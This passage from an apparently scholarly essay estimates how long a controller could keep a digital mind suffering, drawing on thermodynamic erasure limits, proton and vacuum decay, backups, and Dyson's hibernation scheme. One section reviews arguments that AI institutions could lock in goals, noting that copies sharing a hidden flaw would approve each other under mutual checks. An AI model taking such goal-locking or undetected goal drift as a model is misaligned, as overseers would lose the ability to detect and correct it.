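The figure of 10^80 seems to be a mistake. The stated power and duration give 1.8 × 10^62 joules, enough for 7 × 10^84 erasures even at today's much higher sky temperature. At the stated temperature, that energy would be enough for about 2.5 × 10^90. The other two totals agree with the same formula.

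The last case is possible only in theory. Performing 10^115 erasures at that rate would take about 10^132 years, far longer than the roughly 10^100 years that a black hole with the mass of a galaxy would survive. A mind that needed 10^15 erasures per subjective second would take 10^32 external years to experience one second.

The machine's size has a fairly modest effect on how much thinking it can do. Ord gives the radius of the largest structures that gravity can hold together as about 10 million light years, so the expansion of space would pull a supercluster-sized machine apart unless something else held it together. At the same power, a machine with a radius of 10 million light years would run about four times warmer than the larger one and get a quarter as many erasures from its fuel.

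Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object to the argument for waiting. They say that computers use up negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from equilibrium, and that one bit of it is enough to erase one bit of memory, whatever the temperature of the background radiation. On their reading, which Sandberg confirmed was fair, the argument for waiting assumes that the entropy from erasing bits has to go into that radiation. It could instead go into matter that is not yet in equilibrium.

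Suppose the controller has two large blocks of matter, one hot and one cold. An engine running on the heat flowing between them can power the erasing machine, which moves entropy from the memory into the cold block. This works until the two blocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how far the blocks were from equilibrium at the start. Since this process doesn't use the sky, the controller gains nothing by waiting for the sky to cool.

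Waiting starts to help once the blocks have reached equilibrium, because the only remaining temperature difference is then between the matter and the sky. If the matter is at temperature T_R, the sky is at T, and r = T_R/T, Bennett and colleagues show that the number of bits the controller can erase is proportional to

r − 1 − ln r.

This is about 0.31 when the matter is twice as hot as the sky, and about 992 when it is 1,000 times as hot. A controller who waited for the larger difference would get over 3,000 times as many erasures. One who used every tiny difference as soon as it appeared would get almost none, because halving each temperature drop doubles the number of rounds but cuts the erasures in each round to a quarter.

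Even then, the controller could postpone the need to wait by enclosing some background radiation in an insulated container. As the sky cooled, the container and the rest of the controller's matter would provide new temperature differences, and the entropy would stay in matter the controller could reuse. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only after a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to equilibrium.

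Their objection to the general claim is convincing, because the present universe, with hot stars in cold space, is very far from equilibrium. Heat could also be put into large black holes, which are already much colder than the sky. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-17 kelvin, and Sandberg and colleagues mention such black holes as an alternative to the background radiation. But a controller who radiated waste heat into today's sky would still lose most of the benefit available later. Both sides also rely on simplified models. Bennett and colleagues point out that the thinning background radiation may absorb heat too slowly, or hold too little of it, for either argument to work as stated.

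The dispute over how much suffering is physically possible is mainly about timing. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, a controller who wants to maximize the total must first leave the minds switched off for a very long time. If Bennett and colleagues are right, the suffering could begin at once without reducing the eventual total, provided the controller did not radiate the waste heat into space.

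### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that destroy information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 0. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so the gate has destroyed information. A gate that passes on its inputs along with the answer destroys no information and could in principle run backwards.

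Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation reversibly. It records every intermediate result, copies the final answer into blank memory, and then retraces its steps in reverse. Retracing undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them, so afterwards only the answer takes up new memory. It is unclear whether a digital mind would live through the retraced steps a second time.

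Reversible steps have no minimum energy use, but they do lose some energy to something like friction. Running more slowly reduces this loss but gives errors more time to build up. If a step takes time τ, friction produces entropy of about a/τ and errors add about bτ, where a and b depend on the hardware. The sum is smallest when τ = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab). So as long as the hardware makes errors at a fixed rate, each step uses up some negentropy at any speed.

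Existing technology is far from reversible in practice. Gurses cites superconducting circuits that use 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per switching element, which is below the Landauer limit at room temperature. But these circuits run at 4.2 kelvin, and refrigeration raises their total energy use to between about 30 and 30,000 times that limit.

A mind also has to erase some information because its memory is finite. Once that memory is full, the mind has to overwrite something to remember anything new. It can clear an old memory reversibly only by retracing the steps that formed it, or by using a copy of the same information elsewhere.

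Errors would force further erasures even in a mind that never formed a new memory. Heat can knock a stored bit over the barrier between its two states, and quantum tunneling can carry it through. Lower temperatures and heavier, larger components make such errors rarer, but not impossible. When a machine corrects an error, it moves information about the error into a spare bit, which it must erase before using again.

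Correcting errors could take few erasures. The minimum entropy that a reset must remove depends on how unpredictable the bit is, so resetting a spare bit that almost always reads 0 can remove very little. If one in 10^15 operations goes wrong at random, and the mind performs 10^15 operations per subjective second, correcting the errors would require erasing only about 50 bits per subjective second. Leaving aside friction and new memories, this mind could live through 2 × 10^13 times as much subjective time on the same energy budget as a mind that erased a bit at every operation.

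Krauss and Starkman's limit of 1.35 × 10^120 therefore counts only irreversible steps. A mind on very good reversible hardware could take far more steps in total. But if each subjective second requires some fixed minimum of erasures, however small, a finite number of erasures allows only a finite amount of subjective time.

### From erasures to years of experience

We convert these budgets into subjective time by assuming, as before, 10^15 operations per subjective second, and that each operation erases one bit. The subjective time would be 1/64 as long on hardware that erased 64 bits per operation, and could be far longer on reversible hardware.

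The first two rows of the table give smaller energy budgets for comparison. Gurses gives the world's energy supply in 2025 as 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10^20 joules. A formula that Sandberg and colleagues use puts the Sun's lifetime output at about 1.2 × 10^44 joules. Both rows assume perfectly efficient bit erasure at room temperature.

| Budget | Bits erased | Total subjective years |
|---|---|---|
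| World energy supply in 2025 | 2 × 10^41 | 7 × 10^18 |
| The Sun's lifetime output | 4 × 10^64 | 10^42 |
| Supercluster used up in 10^33 years, as published by Sandberg and colleagues | 10^80 | 3 × 10^57 |
| The same case, recalculated | 2.5 × 10^90 | 8 × 10^67 |
| Supercluster at 10^-8 kelvin | 10^93 | 3 × 10^70 |
| Supercluster near 10^-30 kelvin | 10^115 | 3 × 10^92 |
| Krauss and Starkman's limit | 1.35 × 10^120 | 4 × 10^97 |
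| Gurses' entropy limit | 5 × 10^122 | 2 × 10^100 |

Even the figure in the first row is about 500 million times the age of the universe. Real computers would get much less thinking from the same energy. El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer in the world rankings through 2025, uses about 1.6 × 10^-11 joules for each arithmetic operation, nearly 6 billion times the room-temperature Landauer limit for one bit. At that efficiency, and ignoring losses in generating the electricity, the world's energy supply for one year would provide about 1.2 billion subjective years, enough for 1.2 billion minds to run at human speed for a year.

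These figures are totals for every mind that shares the budget. A controller could divide the 3 × 10^57 years in the third row into about 4 × 10^55 lives of 80 years each, but couldn't give all those years to one mind. A single mind running at a speed-up of 10^9 for the full 10^33 years would live through 10^42 subjective years. Using up the whole budget in that time would take 3 × 10^15 such minds running at once.

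## What would destroy the machine, and when?

A single mind could live through 10^42 subjective years only if it kept running for roughly 10^33 external years. The controller can replace worn-out machines, so the limit depends on how long matter remains to build new ones and on whether anyone keeps building them.

### A timetable of decay

In *A Dying Universe*, Adams and Laughlin (1996) worked out what known physics implies for stars, galaxies and black holes up to about 10^100 years from now. They call it an "article of faith" that the laws of physics will stay the same that long. The table combines their figures with other estimates, all of which rest on the same assumption.

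| What happens | External years from now |
|---|---|
| Galaxies run out of gas for new stars | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| The smallest stars burn out | about 10^13 |
| Galaxies lose most of their stars | 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Protons decay, if they decay at all | probably more than 10^34 |
| Solid matter flows like a liquid | 10^65 |
| Black holes of a few solar masses evaporate | 10^67 to 10^69 |
| The largest black holes evaporate | 10^96 to 10^100 |
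| Empty space itself decays, if it is unstable | perhaps 10^139 |
| Slow fusion destroys the last white dwarfs, if protons never decay | up to 10^1100 |

The first three events would be inconvenient for a controller but not fatal. Small stars live longest because they burn their fuel slowly. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass shines for about 10^13 years, a thousand times as long as the Sun. Once the gas has run out, new stars will form only from occasional collisions between brown dwarfs, which are objects slightly too small to shine as stars.

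Galaxies then break up because stars exchange energy when they pass close to each other. Over many encounters, most stars gain enough speed to escape, while the rest sink towards the black hole at the centre. Sandberg and colleagues give a time of 10^16 years in one passage and 10^19 in another, and Adams and Laughlin give a range of 10^15 to 10^25 years. A controller who had stored fuel and moved the machine well away from other stars would not need starlight or a galaxy.

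### Do protons decay?

Every atom contains protons, so a machine made of atoms can't outlast them. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, a lone proton is stable. But many physicists suspect that three of the four known forces are aspects of a single force. Grand unified theories, which describe such a force, usually include very heavy particles that can turn a proton into lighter particles. In the decay that physicists look for most, a proton becomes a positron, the antimatter partner of the electron, and a neutral pion, which almost immediately turns into light. Neutrons inside atomic nuclei would decay in similar ways.

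The heavier the intermediate particle, the rarer the decay. *Exploring the Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories with Gauge Mediation* (2026) gives the lifetime as about

10^35 years × (M / 10^16 GeV)^4,

where M is the mass of the intermediate particle and 10^16 GeV is roughly 10^16 times the mass of a proton. Doubling that mass makes protons last 16 times as long. Since no experiment can produce such heavy particles, theory doesn't fix the lifetime even to within a few powers of ten.

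A detector can test for a proton lifetime of 10^34 years by watching an enormous number of protons for a few decades. Super-Kamiokande is a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water in a Japanese mine, with more than 11,000 light sensors facing inwards to catch the flash from a decay. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) reports no candidates for decay into a positron and a pion in data equivalent to watching 450,000 tonnes of water for a year. That much water contains about 1.5 × 10^35 protons. If protons decayed this way with a lifetime of 10^34 years, about 15 of them should have done so, although the detector would have missed some.

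The resulting lower limit on the proton's lifetime is 2.4 × 10^34 years. According to the *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026), a proposal for NASA's physics programme, experiments have already ruled out the simplest grand unified theory, which predicted a lifetime of about 10^30 years. A larger detector, Hyper-Kamiokande, should start in 2028 and could detect proton decay if the lifetime is no more than about 10^35 years.

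This limit applies only to one kind of decay. In *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0*, Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026) looked for decays that produce two pions and found one candidate of each type, about what they expected from neutrinos that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere. They set lower limits on the proton's lifetime of 7.2 × 10^33 and 4.5 × 10^33 years for these decays. For decays in which a particle escapes unseen, *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) gives lower limits of 1.72 × 10^33 and 0.61 × 10^33 years. If protons mostly decay in a way that is harder to detect, their lifetime could therefore be somewhat shorter than the best-known figure suggests. We use 10^34 years as a round figure, but the true lifetime could be far longer, or protons might never decay.

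### What happens to matter if protons last

Even at very low temperatures, atoms in a solid occasionally tunnel past their neighbours. Sandberg and colleagues cite Dyson's estimate that this makes matter behave like a liquid over about 10^65 years. A circuit would lose its shape long before its atoms disappeared, but the tunnelling is so slow that a maintenance system could easily put the atoms back.

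Black holes last longer than this, and for a machine running on stored energy they could be the last large reserves. A black hole loses mass through Hawking radiation at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its mass, so its lifetime is proportional to the cube of its mass. It starts to shrink only when the sky is colder than it is, which Sandberg and colleagues estimate will happen about 520 billion years from now for a black hole of a billion solar masses. The lifetimes in the table could be too short. *From Capture to Collapse* (2025) describes a proposed "memory burden" effect, in which quantum effects slow the evaporation once a black hole has lost part of its mass.

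Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024), in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants*, argue that everything with gravity evaporates, not only black holes. Quantum theory allows pairs of particles to appear briefly in empty space and annihilate each other. A strong electric field can pull such a pair apart, so both particles survive. Falcke and colleagues think the uneven pull of gravity around any massive object does the same, and that the energy for the new particles comes from the object.

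On their account, an object's lifetime depends mainly on its density ρ and is proportional to ρ^(−3/2). Neutron stars would last about 10^68 years and white dwarfs about 10^78, far less than the 10^1100 years that an earlier calculation allowed. The Moon would last 3 × 10^89 years and a body as dense as water about 10^90. Falcke and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each star as uniformly dense, don't know whether an isolated proton could decay in this way, and see little hope of testing the effect on large objects.

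Other physicists have criticized the method, which the same three authors introduced in 2023. Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla (2023), in *Comment on "Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation"*, showed that for a purely magnetic field its central formula gives a negative probability of creating particles, where the exact answer is zero. Wondrak, van Suijlekom and Falcke (2023), in *Reply to "Comment on 'Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation'"*, answered that magnetic fields involve more complicated particle paths than electric fields or black holes do. But Hertzberg and Loeb (2023), in *Inconsistency with De Sitter Spacetime*, found a problem that does not involve magnetic fields. When they applied the method to an empty universe with a cosmological constant, it gave a temperature about 4.3 times the accepted de Sitter temperature and a rate of particle production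 about 52 times too high.

In *Complex effective actions and gravitational pair creation*, Akhmedov, Diakonov and Schubert (2024) pointed to a missing condition that appears to rule out particle creation wherever gravity does not change with time, but said this needed more careful study. In *Nonlocal effective action and particle creation in D dimensions*, Boasso, Franchino Viñas and Mazzitelli (2024) traced the mistake in detail. The full formula contains a factor that is zero for any unchanging field. The 2023 calculation neglected how the field varies from place to place, which left this factor undefined, and then set it to one half. The same reasoning would imply that a field with a constant mass creates particles out of nothing. Boasso and colleagues conclude that weak, unchanging gravity creates no particles, though they allow that an event horizon may change the answer, so Hawking's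 radiation from black holes is unaffected.

These criticisms are convincing, and 10^78 years is probably not a real limit on white dwarfs. The limit would make little difference to the machine anyway, because even by Falcke and colleagues' formula, ordinary solid matter would survive for around 10^90 years.

### Could space itself decay?

The Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, has the same value throughout empty space. Measurements of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that the field may have lower energy at a different value. If so, a quantum fluctuation could one day produce a small bubble of the lower-energy state, which would grow at nearly the speed of light. Inside the bubble, particles would have different masses and atoms as we know them could not exist. The bubble would arrive without warning, and nothing it reached could be repaired.

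In *Scale-Invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (2017), Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz calculated a lifetime of 10^139 years for our universe, with 95% confidence that it exceeds 10^58 years. The range is wide because the result is extremely sensitive to the mass of the top quark and the strength of the strong nuclear force. Space could also be completely stable, and unknown particles could change the result in either direction. A controller could protect the mind only by keeping copies in galaxies beyond each other's event horizons, where no single bubble of vacuum decay could reach them all.

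### How far repair can stretch the limits

If protons have a lifetime of 10^34 years, a machine with a mass of one kilogram loses a proton or neutron about once every 17 million years. Replacing them is easy as long as there is spare matter. But the spare matter is decaying too. If the controller starts with N particles and each has a lifetime τ, about N × e^(−t/τ) remain after time t. A machine that needs at least N_min particles can therefore last for

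τ × ln(N / N_min).

An enormous stock helps little because the time it lasts grows only with the logarithm of its size. An Earth's worth of matter would keep a one-kilogram machine supplied for about 57 lifetimes. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the stars in a large supercluster total 2.7 × 10^45 kilograms. That much matter would last about 105 lifetimes, or 10^36 years.

A black hole keeps its energy when protons decay, so a controller might use that energy to make new protons, along with an equal number of antiprotons. By Falcke and colleagues' figures, a black hole of 1.44 solar masses radiates 2.7 × 10^-28 watts. If the controller could capture all of it, it could create one pair every 35 billion years, enough to maintain about half a gram of protons. The black hole in the galaxy M87, with six billion solar masses, would last much longer but radiates so weakly that it could maintain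 only about 16,000 protons. A spinning black hole could release energy faster, so a hundred lifetimes is not an absolute maximum. The largest black holes survive for 10^100 years, but that is of little use to a machine made of atoms if the atoms can't be replaced.

### The combined limit for one mind

Energy, speed and hardware together limit how long one mind can suffer. If E is the energy budget, c the energy each subjective second costs, L the external time for which hardware can last, and s the speed-up, the mind's total subjective time is at most the smaller of

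E / c and L × s.

Suppose the hardware lasts one proton lifetime of 10^34 years and the speed-up is 10^8, at the cautious end of the range that signal delay allows. Then L × s is 10^42 subjective years, or 3 × 10^49 subjective seconds. At 10^15 bit erasures per subjective second, the mind would need 3 × 10^64 erasures. Each erasure takes at least 2.9 × 10^-23 joules at 3 kelvin, so the run needs about 9 × 10^41 joules, the energy in the mass of 1.7 Earths.

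Spread over 10^34 years, this is only about three watts. The machine also has to get rid of its heat, and a surface at 3 kelvin radiates only about 4.6 millionths of a watt per square metre. It would therefore need about 0.6 square kilometres of radiator, which is the surface area of a sphere some 450 metres across. Today it would need about three times that area, because the sky is still at 2.7 kelvin and radiates heat back. The radiator's size wouldn't slow the mind down, because only the part that computes has to be small enough for fast signals, but something would have to carry the heat out to the radiator.

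The controller might not need a way to turn matter into energy. If protons have a lifetime of 10^34 years, their decay in 1.7 Earth masses of rock would release about three watts. Some of this energy would escape as neutrinos, and the output would gradually fall.

For a single mind, hardware life and speed become limits long before energy. Sandberg and colleagues' supercluster running at 10^-8 kelvin would have enough energy for 3 × 10^70 subjective years, about 10^28 times what this mind could use. With all the supercluster's stars as a reserve, the mind could keep running at three watts for about 47 proton lifetimes, or 5 × 10^43 subjective years. By then, only about 1.7 Earth masses of the reserve would remain, and the mind would have to slow down as that decayed.

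If matter decays too soon, even a whole population of minds would also be unable to use up the largest energy budgets. Using up the supercluster's fuel at 10^-8 kelvin takes 5.7 × 10^44 years. Even if spare matter could extend the hardware's life to 105 proton lifetimes, the proton lifetime would have to be at least 5 × 10^42 years for the hardware to last that long. By the formula for grand unified theories, the heavy particle responsible for the decay would then need a mass of nearly 10^18 GeV, almost a hundred times the benchmark value. If protons never decay, the energy budget is again the tighter limit, unless something else stops the machine first.

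### Accidents, enemies and changes of mind

A machine that physics would allow to run for 10^34 years could still stop at any time. An asteroid might hit it, a software error might corrupt the mind and its backups, or an enemy might destroy it. The controller might also lose interest, or a successor might be horrified and switch it off.

If the chance of a permanent stop is the same every year, h, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t, and the mean survival time is about 1/h years. A controller with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year would last a thousand years on average. At a speed-up of 10^8, that would be 10^11 subjective years, about seven times the present age of the universe. For an even chance of lasting 10^34 years, the yearly risk would have to be below 7 × 10^-35.

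A small number of backups can reduce some risks to this level. Suppose there are 18 copies, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction every year, and the controller replaces lost copies at the end of each year. The chance of losing all 18 in the same year is 10^-36. Over 10^34 years, the total risk of losing every copy would be about 1%.

If nothing else limits the machine's lifetime, a constant yearly risk of destruction, however small, makes its eventual destruction certain. For the machine to have any chance of surviving forever, the yearly risks must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each year is safer than the last, but the sum is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and the chance is exactly one half. A controller could achieve the second pattern by adding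 one more copy each time the machine's age grew tenfold, if each copy had an independent 1% yearly risk. But the number of copies would have to grow without limit, which is impossible with a finite stock of matter.

Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that a mind that hibernates to save energy needs something to wake it up, and that "all alarm clocks eventually fail". If the alarm failed, a suffering mind would not wake, and its suffering would end.

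The backup calculation is weak because it assumes that copies fail independently. Copies in different galaxies are unlikely to be hit by the same asteroid, but they may all run the same faulty software, and they all depend on the same controller. If the controller decides to stop, the number of copies makes no difference. Sandberg and colleagues' scenario of a civilization that waits for the universe to cool has a similar weakness. They assume that the civilization can coordinate its members and defend its territory for the whole wait, and they accept that their hypothesis fails if nobody can reliably defend such a territory against invasion.

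Competition for resources threatens one mind less than it threatens a large population, because a rival would gain far less by seizing three watts than by seizing a supercluster. But the mind's low power use wouldn't deter people who object to its captivity, and the controller would have to defeat every attempt they made to end it.

### Could a controller's goals stay fixed?

Human institutions change their goals partly because their members die and their successors interpret the founders' wishes differently. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything relevant at least as well as people, could remove this source of change.

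The argument has three steps. First, digital storage with error correction can preserve a detailed description of someone's goals without losing any information. The description could include an emulation of a person's brain, which later generations of AI could consult about cases the founders never considered. Second, with enough investment, people could build an institution of AI systems that faithfully pursues those goals. Such systems don't age, and the institution could check them against each other or restart them from stored originals if they began to drift from the goals. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. Spreading it over many places would protect it from natural disasters, so the main remaining outside threat would be another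 civilization.

The second step is the most doubtful because it requires a reliable way to give AI systems the intended goals and to detect when they have acquired different ones. If every copy has the same hidden flaw, the copies will all approve it when they check each other. Restarting from an original removes drift, but also whatever the system has learned. An adviser restored from the distant past might understand too little of the present to give useful instructions, and if it spent long enough learning about the present, it might change its mind.

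The third step also assumes that rivals have already joined or lost. An institution with strong competitors might have to change its goals to survive, or might be destroyed. Even for an institution with no rivals, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't claim anything close to 10^34 years. A trillion years is shorter by 22 powers of ten, and a yearly risk that is acceptable over a trillion years would be far too large over the longer period.

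They argue only that lock-in is feasible, which is little evidence about what goals anyone would lock in. An institution that could preserve a cruel goal for a trillion years could just as well enforce a ban on tormenting digital minds. But if a cruel goal did last that long, a mind running at a speed-up of 10^8 would suffer for 10^20 subjective years, about seven billion times the age of the universe.

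## Could a mind think forever on a finite store of energy?

A finite store of energy must run out if every subjective second uses at least some fixed amount, but it can last forever if the amount used keeps falling. For example, a mind that used half of its remaining energy on each subjective year would always have some left for the next. Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, argued that minds could live in roughly this way in a universe that expands and cools forever. He assumed that gravity would keep slowing the expansion, but nearly two decades later astronomers found that it is speeding up.

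### Thinking slowly to save energy

Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on how matter is arranged, not on what kind of matter it is. Otherwise, he accepted, minds would always need warm bodies and would die out when free energy ran short. He also assumed what he called the biological scaling hypothesis. Suppose somebody copies a creature, reducing every energy by the same factor, and puts the copy in surroundings colder by that factor. According to the hypothesis, the copy has the same experiences as the original, but more slowly by that factor.

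Quantum mechanics makes this plausible, because the rate at which a system changes is proportional to the energies involved. Heat would also disturb the copy no more than the original, since its effect depends on the ratio of energy to temperature. But a controller couldn't just cool an existing machine. A snake, for example, slows down much more than in proportion to its temperature when it gets cold. Each temperature needs its own design, and Dyson couldn't say what would serve as nerves or memory in a mind close to absolute zero. He also acknowledged that no experiment could test the hypothesis.

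If the hypothesis is true, the speed of thought is proportional to the temperature T, and the subjective time up to external time t is

u(t) = f ∫ T(t′) dt′.

Dyson chose the constant f so that a person, at about 300 kelvin, lives through one "moment of consciousness" each second. A fast computer would have a larger f, but this doesn't affect whether the total is infinite.

Each moment also produces a fixed amount of entropy, Q. Dyson estimated Q from the 200 watts of heat that a person gives off, and got about 10^23 bits per moment. The energy cost of producing entropy is proportional to temperature, so each moment costs kQT. Since the number of moments per second is also proportional to T, the mind uses power at a rate of

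kfQT².

A mind at 150 kelvin would therefore think half as fast as one at 300 kelvin but use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy.

Suppose the controller lowers the temperature in proportion to t^(-p), where t is the age of the universe. The mind's subjective time is then proportional to the integral of t^(-p), and its energy use to the integral of t^(-2p). The integral of t^(-a) out to infinity is finite if a is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. So if p is above 1/2 and at most 1, the mind seems to get infinite subjective time from finite energy.

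### The problem of waste heat

The mind also has to get rid of its heat, and cold objects radiate very poorly. Dyson proved that the power a radiator can give off is at most proportional to NT³, where N is the number of electrons it contains. As the mind cools, its waste heat falls as T² while the radiator's capacity falls as T³, so below some temperature the heat can't escape fast enough. That temperature is about

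(Q/N) × 10^-12 kelvin.

For humanity as a whole, Dyson estimated Q at 10^33 bits and N at 10^42, the number of electrons in the Earth's biosphere. These values give a minimum temperature of 10^-21 kelvin. Once humanity had cooled that far, it would use energy at a constant rate until the store was empty. A controller could lower the minimum by simplifying the mind, which reduces Q, but a mind simplified too far could no longer suffer.

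Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the mind stops thinking at intervals while its radiator keeps shedding heat. If the mind is awake for a fraction g of the time, its average speed, average power and minimum temperature are all multiplied by g. The mind can keep cooling forever by sleeping for a growing share of the time.

Suppose g falls in proportion to T, and T in proportion to t^-p. Then the totals are

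subjective time ∝ ∫ t^-2p dt

energy ∝ ∫ t^-3p dt.

The subjective time is infinite if 2p is at most 1, and the energy used is finite if 3p is greater than 1. Both conditions hold if p is above 1/3 and at most 1/2. The table gives the total subjective time and energy use from now on for several values of p. Each total is a multiple of the subjective time the mind would experience, or the energy it would use, if it ran at its starting rate for 13.8 billion years, the present age of the universe.

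| p | Total subjective time | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | infinite | infinite |
| 3/8 | infinite | 8 |
| 1/2 | infinite | 2 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 1 |

With p = 1/4, the mind cools too slowly to save enough energy. With p = 2/3, it slows down so quickly that it experiences at most three units of subjective time, although it never stops.

For the case p = 3/8, Dyson found that a society as complex as humanity could think forever on 6 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in about four and a half hours (he wrote eight). The same formula gives about 6 × 10^20 joules for one person, which is the world's energy supply in 2025. A mind that erased only 10^15 bits per subjective second, as we have been assuming, would need about a hundred-millionth of that, which a one-gigawatt power plant generates in less than two hours.

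The mind would have to become extremely slow. Suppose it starts today at 300 kelvin and human speed. When the universe is 10^30 years old, its temperature will be about 10 millionths of a kelvin. One subjective second will take nearly 11 months, and the mind will then have to sleep for 25 million years before the next. Its subjective time grows only as the fourth root of external time. We saw that a mind running at a speed-up of 10^8 could live through 10^42 subjective years in 10^34 external years. The hibernating mind would need about 10^135 external years to live through as many subjective years.

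A mind that thinks forever would also need hardware that lasts forever. Dyson assumed for simplicity that protons never decay, but even stable protons might not be enough. Any lump of matter heavier than the lightest possible black hole has a minute chance of tunnelling into a denser state and becoming a black hole. Dyson thought this lightest mass was probably about 2 × 10^-5 grams. In that case, an object the size of a person would collapse after about 10^(10^26) years. Dust grains less than about a tenth of a millimetre across would last forever, so minds in the very distant future might have to live in clouds of dust.

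### Could a controller keep collecting fuel?

Hibernation would be unnecessary if a controller could keep finding new energy. But Krauss and Starkman argue, in the paper they posted in 1999, that nobody could collect more than a finite amount of energy, even in a universe without an event horizon.

The expansion of the universe dilutes the available fuel. When distances double, the density of matter falls by a factor of 8, and the energy density of radiation falls by a factor of 16 because each photon also loses half its energy. A machine can wait for gravity to bring matter in, but beyond a certain distance the expansion outpaces gravity. If the machine travels to find matter instead, the expansion slows it down, and it has to spend energy to keep moving.

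Krauss and Starkman consider using a black hole to collect radiation, because its capturing area grows with the square of its mass. Even under their most generous assumptions, it could collect without limit only if it started with around 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe.

They also consider cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. A string keeps the same energy per metre as space expands, so a civilization might try to cut an infinitely long one and consume it from the loose end. But if strings can break, they will also break on their own. Black holes would form along them and swallow the rest.

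Gravity never stops gathering matter in only one kind of universe, a flat one that contains only matter. Krauss and Starkman think that the ever larger structures there would eventually collapse into black holes, along with anyone living in them. Their survey supports Dyson's starting assumption that the store of energy is finite, but it doesn't prove that every possible method fails, because it covers only the methods they could think of.

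### What would stop a hibernating mind?

Krauss and Starkman then argue that hibernation fails too. One of their objections, that the universe stops cooling, requires a cosmological constant. They intend the others to apply in any universe that expands forever.

Under a cosmological constant, the surroundings never get colder than the de Sitter temperature of about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, and refrigerating the mind below that would save no energy. Each moment would therefore use at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store would last for only finitely many moments. The mind couldn't get usable energy from the faint radiation at that temperature either, because cooling an object enough for the radiation to warm it would take more energy than the warming could provide.

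The mind in our example would reach this temperature after about 10^95 external years. By then it would have lived about 10^32 subjective years, and it would have enough energy left for roughly twice as many more. *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not* (Overbye, 2002) reported that Dyson agreed life would be doomed if the expansion kept accelerating, but thought the observations might turn out to be wrong.

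A hibernating mind also needs an alarm clock. A clock that runs while the mind sleeps gives off heat, so it has a minimum temperature of its own and will eventually use up the store. In an article for *Scientific American*, Krauss and Starkman imagine a simpler clock, in which two balls drift towards each other and ring a bell when they collide. A longer sleep requires slower balls. But Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from fixing both a ball's position and its speed exactly, so a ball meant to move slowly enough may drift the wrong way.

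The longest sleep this clock can time is roughly md²/ħ, where m is the mass of each ball and d is the distance between them. If we ignore gravity, a clock made of two one-kilogram balls a metre apart would be unreliable for sleeps longer than about 3 × 10^26 years. The mind in our example would need sleeps of that length by the time the universe was about 10^55 years old. Heavier balls or a greater distance would raise the limit, but the clock would have to keep growing to time ever longer sleeps.

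The clock must also work infinitely many times. As with the yearly risks of accident, the chances of failure would have to add up to a finite sum, which is very hard with a finite stock of parts. A controller who stayed awake to wake the mind would need infinite energy too. In their paper, Krauss and Starkman conclude that any clock made from a finite number of particles must eventually fail. In the *Scientific American* article, they say more cautiously that nobody had yet described a clock that could reliably wake a mind on finite energy. They give no general proof of the stronger claim, so they haven't shown that Dyson's plan is impossible, though it still lacks a reliable clock.

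Their next objection is that a mind would lose thermal contact with its surroundings. The background radiation thins out so fast that any one particle will interact with only a finite number of its photons, even in infinite time. After a certain point, the machine will probably never interact with another photon. This matters because reversible computing can use arbitrarily little energy only if the computer stays in equilibrium with its surroundings.

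The machine can radiate into empty space without getting anything back, so it is less obvious why losing contact would stop it from shedding heat. But Krauss and Starkman also doubt that Dyson's formula for radiators holds at very low temperatures. Radiation at 10^-21 kelvin has a typical wavelength of about 300 light years. A machine much smaller than that may have no energy levels close enough together to emit such radiation, and it would then cool far more slowly than the formula predicts. The machine could avoid this by growing as the universe expands, but that would create other difficulties.

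### Running out of states

Krauss and Starkman's most general objection doesn't depend on hibernation or on Dyson's scaling hypothesis. In quantum mechanics, a machine of limited size and energy has only finitely many distinct states. Each irreversible step gives off heat, which leaves the machine and its fuel with less energy. Thinking forever would therefore require infinitely many energy levels, each lower than the last. These levels could fit within a finite range of energy by getting closer together, but no finite system has infinitely many of them. The machine would reach its lowest level after a finite number of steps.

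An electron confined to a one-centimetre box, for instance, needs about 2 × 10^-33 joules to leave its lowest energy level. At temperatures far below 10^-10 kelvin, heat would almost never provide that much. A large machine has many more levels, much closer together, but it too would get stuck in its lowest level at some temperature.

A machine that computed reversibly would stay at the same energy level, but if it kept having new thoughts, its finite memory would eventually force it to erase something. Krauss and Starkman accept that a mind could in principle go on forever if it only reshuffled the same data, but they don't think this deserves to be called life.

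That exception matters more for suffering than it did for their question. People who hope for eternal life want new experiences, but a cruel controller might be satisfied with a mind that repeated the same agony. If repeated agony counts as further suffering, the finite number of states doesn't by itself make the suffering finite. The hardware would still have to run forever without friction or errors, and a machine can correct errors only by erasing bits.

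### Would an analogue mind escape?

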